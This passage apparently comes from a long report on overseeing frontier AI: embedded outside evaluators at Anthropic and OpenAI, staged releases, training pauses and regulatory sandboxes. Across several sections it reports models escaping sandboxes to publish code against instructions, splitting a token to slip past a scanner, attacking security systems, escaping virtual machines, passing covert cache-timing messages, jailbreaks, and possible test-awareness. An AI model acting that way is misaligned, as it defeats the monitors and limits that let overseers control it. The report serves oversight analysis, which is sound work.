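A finding can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues say every audit should state the assumptions it depends on, and its conclusions should lapse when one of them no longer holds. For a model under refinement, this may take days. An outsider's finding about the round-three coding agent lapses when the developer changes the weights in round four, but a finding about who receives the monitor's alarms could remain valid until the company reorganises.

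### Seven questions about an embedded assessment

Embedded assessment is the main attempt so far to reduce how much outsiders have to take on trust. Charnock and colleagues list seven choices that a developer and an evaluator have to make, and recommend how to make each one.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions, or the alignment of the models | All of these, as a minimum |
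| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff or documents | From all of these, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | For a fixed time, a flexible time or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
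| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all of them in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about a serious concern? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body or a government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government if other channels fail |

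Their most useful proposal is that when evaluators make a request for further information that nobody foresaw, the developer should grant it unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and should tell them that reason. A series of weak reasons would itself be informative. Most contracts instead require the evaluator to justify the request.

The recommendation that evaluators stay continuously fits a refinement loop well. A team that visits for six weeks might see the coding agent's first two rounds and never learn how the developer responded to the password in round three. A permanent team could also check whether a repair still works several rounds later. However, it would cost more, and after years of sharing an office with the developer it may come to see things as the developer does. Charnock and colleagues suggest using several evaluation organisations where one lacks the expertise,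 which would also reduce this risk.

Governments have long placed inspectors inside nuclear plants, banks and meat plants, where they have a right to enter by law. Evaluators at AI companies have only the rights they negotiated with the company they are examining, and this difference explains much of the argument over the contracts signed in autumn 2026.

### The contracts at Anthropic and OpenAI

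Anthropic announced arrangements with Accenture in September 2026 and with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced arrangements with four evaluators on 16 November. The contracts vary widely in what the evaluators study and what they may say about it.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Levels of risk, incidents and company practices | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions that it can question in public |
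| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | What Anthropic approves |
| Accenture's AI business, Faculty, at Anthropic | Model evaluations, red-teaming, alignment and safeguards | Not yet as much as METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Two reports, subject to redactions whose effect it can explain |
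| METR at OpenAI | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | Its findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its findings on released models, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, using tools that analyse a model's internals | Some findings, though it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

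Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third tier adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier, and METR is in the third.

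SecureBio is close to the hard case, an evaluator that needs permission to publish. Anthropic has already allowed it to publish a pilot review of an earlier report, and has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. The public knows that this review is under way, so not publishing it would attract attention. But if it were published, readers would not know whether Anthropic had asked for changes before approving it.

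Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic, et l’entreprise ne pourra pas les faire taire* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The evaluators may not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. On paper, this arrangement seems to fit AAL-2.

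Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits them to particular models, periods and claims. OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

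Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted by thezvi. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records, but if the weekend lies outside the agreed period, it may have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of office rumours, but it also gives the company some control over true statements that only its employees can support.

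Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, has the shortest announced stay. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December, with a more complete assessment planned for early 2027. Its staff can read raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and can ask for more. OpenAI decides on each request, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access.

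Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. This restriction removes much of the public value of its access, because the risks of these models are the hardest to examine from outside. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them.

METR's work at OpenAI covers a narrow subject, but METR can examine checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the chosen training run and set its own priorities within that run. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) reported that the scope of the second assessment, on monitoring, was still under discussion.

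Goodfire's work is the hardest to count as external validation, because it is meant to help OpenAI debug and align its models. A team that helps correct a model is poorly placed to judge whether the correction succeeded, though the work may well make OpenAI's models safer. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

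The financial arrangements vary just as much. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, which provides computing, devices and a workspace. Anthropic expected METR to use its own funding. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their joint effort. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the partnership isn't exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. This should make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, though no less dependent on the AI industry.

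These terms are better than those of the pilot review at OpenAI in summer 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who had an escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. This allowed the quiet editing described in the earlier example, although METR and Redwood were open about the restriction. Apollo and Transluce have secured the right to explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

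### Measuring the contracts against the Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an organisation that sets standards for outside evaluation, had published its own demands before most of these contracts existed. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

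1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, access, terms and findings. They can speak directly to the company's board, and redactions are narrow and limited in time.
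4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding would survive such a dispute.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who assess comparable risks, including private conversations with relevant staff. The only exceptions are for sensitive data of customers and other outsiders.

Anthropic's contract with METR comes closest to meeting the conditions, but it misses part of the fifth because the signatories allow no exception for model architecture. Anthropic's contract with SecureBio fails the editorial control requirement as long as SecureBio needs approval to publish. Accenture's direct funding doesn't violate the first condition by itself, since the letter rules out only payment that depends on findings. But much of Accenture's business is helping companies and governments adopt AI, so it has an interest in customers trusting the models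 it assesses.

OpenAI satisfies the second condition better than the others by bringing in four organisations with different specialities, but it falls well short on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the evaluation teams and decides which staff they can speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but evaluators' own announcements confirm important parts of the objection. OpenAI has also acknowledged that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR proposed in October.

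The fourth condition is the hardest to satisfy by contract. A company can punish an evaluator without suing it, by choosing a different one when the pilot ends. Evaluators would be better protected if access didn't depend on an invitation.

Much of the criticism of OpenAI concerns a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September that evaluators would have employee-like access. Von Arx pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

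OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, which is only partly right. The Forum had published its conditions two months earlier and also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 was among the first to use. However, the standard is voluntary, and a pilot is a reasonable way to learn which terms work. It will be easier to judge OpenAI's intentions from the terms it offers for the second round.

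Anthropic's contract is more generous, but in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. They receive as much material as employees do and also have to design their own tests, so they will spend much of their time keeping up. Anthropic compares METR's role to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice.

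Krell is right about the volume. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack handled it only by leaving most of the reading to unreliable AI agents. But a small team can be valuable if it chooses what to examine and the company can't predict the choice. If six people check one alarm in fifty at random, the company's staff have a reason to handle all fifty properly. The team can also estimate how often the company mishandles alarms, though it will probably miss a failure that happened only once.

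### Security and trade secrets

Developers limit what evaluators see and publish mainly because a leak could help attackers or competitors, and because an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. According to NDTV, Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

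The concern has some basis. METR disclosed in August that it had had two notable security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. The key gave access to nothing secret, but the evaluators' systems would be an attractive target if they held a developer's training data.

Embedding partly addresses this problem. Evaluators who work in the developer's offices and on its devices can see sensitive material without taking a copy home. Charnock and colleagues also suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, separating them from unrelated work and making them wait before they join a competitor. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

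Such measures control what information leaves the building, and security is a good reason for them. It is a much weaker reason to let evaluators speak only to a short list of approved employees. An evaluator who can already read source code and training data learns few additional trade secrets by asking an engineer how often people ignore alarms. The list mainly makes the evaluator less likely to hear something the company didn't expect.

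Model architecture is a more difficult case, because evaluators will remember what they learn about it after they leave. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so Anthropic has a plausible reason to withhold the details. But architecture can affect safety. If a new design lets a model do more of its thinking without writing anything down, an evaluator who can't see the design may notice that the reasoning has become harder to read and not know why. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details after an internal review when they matter enough. This seems a fair compromise if METR can report each refusal.

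The developer also needs a way to remove dangerous details from a report. An evaluator testing the coding agent might discover a command that disables the monitor. Publishing the command would help attackers, but the company can delete it and leave the sentence that says the monitor can be disabled. Removing that sentence too would protect the company's reputation more than its security. OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo Research for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. A developer and an evaluator may still disagree about whether a redaction protects security or reputation, so it helps that Transluce can take such disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee.

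### What the law requires

Most companies' own safety policies let the company decide whether to use outside evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it when it is "available and feasible". Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November contracts support this pledge.

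The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to have adequately qualified, independent external evaluators evaluate their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test whether their safeguards work. They must also hire a third party for an independent audit every year.

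The Illinois audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, so it is closer to certification than to an open-ended investigation. An auditor could confirm that the coding agent's developer had published everything it was required to without asking why the fifth round was clean.

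## Releasing a model in stages

Even if the outside evaluators find nothing wrong with the coding agent after its clean fifth round, it has still never worked for a customer. The sixth assumption is that releasing it in stages will reveal problems the earlier checks missed, early enough for someone to undo the harm.

In a staged deployment, the developer can gradually admit more users, grant the agent more permissions, or let it work longer before anyone looks at the result. For example, ten engineers might first use the coding agent to suggest repairs, then allow it to change code itself, then leave it running overnight. Each step needs its own decision, because an agent that behaves well in ten-minute sessions with a thousand users may still misbehave when it works for one user for ten hours.

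OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of company leaders makes recommendations about safeguards, top management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

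OpenAI was early to try staged release, with its language model GPT-2. In February 2019 it published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported no strong evidence of misuse up to that point. During the delay, outside partners studied how convincing readers found the text, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised the largest model's output about 95 percent of the time. But the delay could last only until someone else was able and willing to publish a similar model, and two graduate students released their own replica of the full-size version in August.

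### What a clean stage proves

Release can reveal faults that a sandbox misses simply because customers use a model far more often than testers do. Let p be the chance that one use goes wrong. If the uses are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

The chance of seeing no failures in n uses falls to 5 percent when np equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n uses without a failure, the developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

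Completing 10,000 tasks without a failure puts the coding agent's failure rate below 0.03 percent. But a rate of 0.03 percent would still mean 30,000 failures if customers gave the agent 100 million tasks.

The size of each step matters more than the length of the clean record. After n tasks without a failure, the record still allows (3/n) × kn = 3k failures in a stage with k times as many tasks, whatever the value of n. A single jump from 10,000 tasks to 100 million allows 30,000 failures, while four tenfold steps allow about 30 each, provided the developer stops at the first failure and repairs the fault before continuing.

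The developer also has to notice that failure quickly. At 100,000 tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.03 percent produces 30 failures a day. OpenAI took 55 days to recognise what its agents had been doing on the internet in 2026. A delay that long would allow 1,650 failures.

All of this assumes that later uses resemble earlier ones, which is often false. The first users are usually the developer's own engineers, who know the tool and give it sensible tasks. Suppose 1 percent of customers' tasks involve deleting old data, which the engineers never request, and the agent gets one in a hundred of those wrong. Customers would see 10,000 failures in 100 million tasks, and the developer could not have predicted them from the engineers' tasks, however many the agent completed without error.

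The rule is also little help in predicting attacks, because attackers search for failures and share what they find. In April 2026, UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A universal jailbreak is a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. Millions of ordinary conversations might never contain one, but once somebody posts one online, the failures that follow are not independent of each other. A developer therefore needs people to attack the model at each stage, as well as people to use it.

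### Internal use of a long-running model

In OpenAI's clearest recent case of a staged release, the tasks became longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company, and the model did things that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. When a sandbox blocked it, the model often kept trying, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user.

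In one internal OpenAI evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest's rules called for submissions on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules, spending an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then publishing its training method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. The disclosure did no obvious damage, but OpenAI could not undo it.

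In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that scored them. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. A control that checks each action separately can miss this, because no single step needs to look forbidden.

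OpenAI paused internal use, built new tests from the failures, and added the monitor that follows a whole session. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. It then restored limited access, and in July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

The small stage worked as intended here, because the fault appeared while few people were using the model and the company could withdraw it. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI published no count of the sessions since access resumed, so the rule of three can't be used to estimate a failure rate from its clean record. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the misses it judged minor included a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did nothing only because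 it timed out.

### Why internal deployment is already exposure

A company may expose people to a model before releasing it, by using it internally. OpenAI acknowledges that risk rises when a model enters internal deployment, because staff can give it access to Slack, code repositories, the company's own infrastructure and more of the internet. Internal deployment involves far fewer users than a public launch, but often much wider permissions. The developer's own copy of a coding agent may be able to reach the training software, the monitors or the weights of other models, while a customer's copy can damage that customer's code.

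The model can also affect later rounds of its own refinement. If an engineer asks the coding agent to repair the grader for round six, a shortcut it takes could change what its successor learns. This could happen even if nobody outside the company used the model.

A company's unreleased models may also be more capable than its public ones. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, citing Axios, describes some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more capable than the public ones. The claim comes from unnamed sources, but it is probably true at least some of the time, since a company has to train and test each model before selling it.

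The research stage before internal deployment is no safer by default. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in tests without OpenAI's misconduct monitors, while the long-running model used by staff had a monitor that could pause it. If a developer adds protections only as a model nears public release, the least corrected versions have the fewest protections. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise says that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

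### Restricting users or restricting permissions

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models with similar hacking abilities in very different ways. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected organisations, so that defenders could find and repair flaws in important software first. OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public. According to Transformer, AISI found that version about as good as Mythos, or slightly worse, at carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI relied on the model and its filters to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users, but allowed such requests from vetted users.

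Anthropic's approach doesn't depend on a filter that a jailbreak can defeat. It also gave evaluators time before any public release, during which Mythos Preview broke out of every container scenario in SandboxEscapeBench. But it requires the company to keep a valuable model secure, and Transformer cited a leak involving Mythos that same month as a sign that Anthropic's security was not good enough. Anthropic also had to choose who could use the model for defense. The US National Security Agency reportedly had the model while the country's civilian cybersecurity agency did not, and foreign central banks worried about being left behind.

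OpenAI's approach spreads the benefits faster, but its safety depends on the filters. AISI, a government institute, found a jailbreak that got past the safeguards. OpenAI says it fixed the jailbreak, and that its own outside testers confirmed the final version blocked every verified serious case. AISI could not properly test that version before release, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the safeguards now worked.

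With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined the two approaches. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of its framework. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). At this level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework requires safeguards while such a model is being developed, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

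OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks and then separated the model's general abilities from its most dangerous ones. Ordinary customers would get Astra with strict cyber limits. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions, and a larger programme for defenders would follow. The testers included the US government, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI said it would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", a condition with no number that an outsider could check.

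In the tests behind the release, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but even 200 tests without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate of 1.5 percent, and OpenAI had trained Astra with the Hugging Face attack in mind.

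Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. This is a good reason to add monitoring and restrict who can use the advanced functions.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that stricter safeguards might also stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user can review the flagged action, but a task sent through the programming interface stops. A developer should count these interruptions at each stage, because if they become too frequent, customers will press for weaker safeguards and the next stage may be less safe.

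### The release that did not happen

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

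This is the clearest public case of a review between stages stopping a release. The reason for stopping was also the right one, because when an agent exceeds its permissions and then describes its work poorly, the fault is harder to discover and handle. The decision was costly for a company competing closely with Anthropic for business customers, which makes it more credible as a safety decision. Still, we can't tell from one cancelled release how many others the same review should have stopped.

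OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers got access on the first day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that the model is rated Critical for cybersecurity and is OpenAI's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. In response, OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters.

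A better score for staying in scope would not be enough to show that OpenAI had fixed what was wrong with GPT-6.1. The new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so the improvement could partly reflect better recognition of the test. Records from internal use would be stronger evidence, particularly records of long tasks in which the agent met an obstacle and could have gone around it. OpenAI announced its contracts with four outside evaluators only the day before the launch, so their assessments can hardly have influenced it.

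### Pausing the training itself

A developer can also stop before it has a finished model to release. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI did so twice, and Anthropic announced a delay.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer, two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment | Smaller training runs and evaluations | The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
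| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Attacks by its own agents on the sandboxes | Training resumed without live internet access |
| Anthropic, November to at least January 2027 | Pretraining of its next flagship model | Smaller internal research | Still in force in early December |

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI wanted more evidence of good behaviour from smaller runs before it started the largest one. This applies staged deployment to training, with computing power increasing at each stage.

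During the September pause after the DNS incident, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack the sandboxes. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that these agents escaped from virtual machines. They also found a way to pass messages by changing the contents of a processor's fast memory and timing how long data took to load. They did this without a network connection, so network rules alone would not have stopped them.

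The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could let an attacker run code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in February without knowing it was dangerous, but had not released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A developer that updated its software promptly would still have had the flaw.

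The 11-day pause exposed real weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired before resuming training. It is harder to judge how much safer the result is. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A route could still exist that is difficult to exploit, or that the monitors would notice only after an agent had used it. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand.

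As of early December 2026, OpenAI's frontier training is running again. The agents practise on stored copies of web pages instead of live sites, and the company says it will keep them offline until better safeguards justify more access. OpenAI says it has also built a control system that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. That is fast enough to interrupt an attack lasting hours, provided somebody gives the instruction, which nobody did in June.

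Anthropic's delay is different because no incident prompted it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work. Whether the delay achieves much will depend more on what Anthropic requires before starting pretraining than on how many weeks it waits.

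### Who could have stopped the next stage

In each of these cases, the company that built the model decided whether to continue. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily" informed the administration of Astra's delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). AISI could test GPT-5.5 and report a jailbreak, but it had no power to make OpenAI wait for it to check the fix before releasing the model.

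OpenAI's board committee is the closest thing to an outside check on its releases. OpenAI says its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" by its internal advisory group and overseen by the committee, but it doesn't promise either. If the committee learns of a release only after managers have planned it, it will also find it hard to say no.

OpenAI and Anthropic both now want firmer rules than they had. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it describes full safety cases as a goal to work towards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further. According to UA.News, he wants a law that would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, and would let a regulator ban a release that is too dangerous.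 AISI, by contrast, says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

The company's staff know the model best and can act within hours, which is a strong argument for letting them stop a stage but a much weaker one for letting them alone start the next. Waiting a few days to start a stage usually costs money but seldom makes anyone less safe. A reasonable division would let any of several people, including an embedded evaluator, stop a run, and require more than one of them to agree before it resumes.

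### Published weights

A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines can withdraw a model, tighten its filters or reduce its permissions. It loses all three options once it publishes the weights, because anyone can keep a copy, remove its safeguards through further training and run it without monitoring. If the coding agent's developer discovers a serious fault the day after release, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make people delete the old one.

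For this reason, it is better to treat publishing the weights as the last stage of a release than as one more kind of access. The developer can still approach it gradually. It can first offer the model through its own service, and before publishing the weights it can attack a version with the safeguards trained away, which others will be able to create. The rule of three is not much help here, because there is no later stage in which to act on a failure.

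Outsiders can study open models without asking permission, and Hugging Face needed one to analyse the July attack when commercial models refused. But open models also limit how long anyone else's staged release can last. Transformer reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models. If the same gap applied to hacking, restricting Mythos Preview would have given defenders roughly until autumn to repair their systems.

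### When a public authority decides

In some trials, a government helps decide what happens at the next stage. Most of these trials concern particular products, such as software that screens job applicants, and the amounts of money involved are small compared with those at frontier developers.

The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, in which a company can develop and test an AI system under official supervision. Amendments in 2026 moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for harm to others. The authority can suspend the testing if it finds a significant risk that nobody can reduce. At the end, the company gets a report it can use when applying for approval of its product.

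The Act also allows companies to test certain high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. They need an authority's approval, but in many cases they can assume they have it if they get no reply within 30 days. A test may last six months and be extended once for another six. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This last condition closely resembles the sixth assumption. It is much easier to meet with a program that ranks job applicants, because an employer can ignore the ranking, than with an agent that sends messages or publishes code.

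So far these sandboxes have produced more guidance than evidence about failures. Spain started early and in 2025 admitted 12 high-risk systems to its first sandbox, which led to guides on complying with the Act. The guides are useful to other companies, but they don't show how often the 12 systems failed. The coding agent could also reach the European market without entering a sandbox, because the Act requires no prior approval for general software of this kind.

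Singapore's version focuses on testing. In a 2025 pilot, its government and the AI Verify Foundation, which it set up to promote AI testing, paired 17 organisations that were deploying AI applications with 16 specialist testing companies. They turned the pilot into a permanent Global AI Assurance Sandbox that July. They reported that participants found it hard to decide what to test for a particular use, often lacked suitable test data, and needed people to check the work of models used as graders. The pairing gives a deployer an outside view at low cost, but the deployer can still launch after an unfavourable result.

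Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals comes closest to a staged deployment with a public authority in charge. In January 2026, the state began allowing a system from the start-up Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor deciding each case. The trial excluded controlled drugs such as opioids. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may act alone in that class.

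If the physicians find no serious error in 250 renewals, the rule of three puts the true rate probably below 1.2 percent, which would still allow up to 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. Doctronic had also reported that its system agreed with doctors in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases, or all but about four. Neither figure shows that the system is safe at scale, though renewing a familiar medicine is less risky than choosing a new one. Reviewing each class of medicine separately is sensible, since a clean record with allergy tablets is little evidence of safety with blood thinners.

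A deliberate attack exposed the trial's known weakness. In March 2026, the security company Mindgard reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin. The Utah trial would not have renewed that drug, so the exclusion protected patients whatever the chatbot wrote. If patients behaved normally, the first 250 cases would not have revealed the problem, and a physician reviewing them would have had no reason to look for it.

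## A procedure that joins the parts

Frontier developers still decide alone whether a model moves to the next stage, even when outsiders have examined it closely. The procedure below would give an evaluator a fixed role in every round of refinement, with its own records and tests and a limited power to stop the refinement. Nobody has run the whole procedure. Companies and evaluators have tried some parts, and others exist only as proposals.

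### Before the first round

The developer and the evaluator first write down the claim they will test. For the coding agent, the claim could be that it repairs bugs in customers' repositories and does not tamper with tests, use credentials nobody gave it, or contact hosts outside an agreed list.

They also have to agree on what counts as the system, which safety engineers call drawing a system boundary. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that a boundary can be too small, leaving out risks the designer is responsible for, or too large, including risks the designer can't control. If the coding agent's boundary contained only the model, nobody would have to show that the package server was safe, and OpenAI lost containment through a server of that kind. A sensible boundary would also include the grader, the monitor and the server, but not the customers'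 own networks. Long doubts that these engineering methods transfer easily to advanced AI. The coding agent gives some reason to agree, since an agent with a password that works on another system can affect things outside any boundary drawn in advance.

The evaluator then writes hidden tasks, each with some temptation to cheat. Suppose it writes 1,000 (all the figures for the five rounds are invented) and divides them into three sets:

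- 200 practice tasks, whose full transcripts the developer may see.
- 200 sibling tasks, each offering the same kind of shortcut as a practice task in a different form. The developer learns at most what kind of fault they revealed.
- 600 final tasks, which the evaluator keeps until the end and answers only with "pass" or "fail".

A sealed machine on the developer's premises can keep these tasks out of the developer's logs without the weights leaving the company, provided the evaluator controls the tasks and logs and the developer controls the weights. The developer's ordinary servers would log every task, and running the tasks on the evaluator's machines would require sending the weights there. The evaluator must then run its own monitor on the sealed machine, and the developer's on-call staff still need a switch that ends the run.

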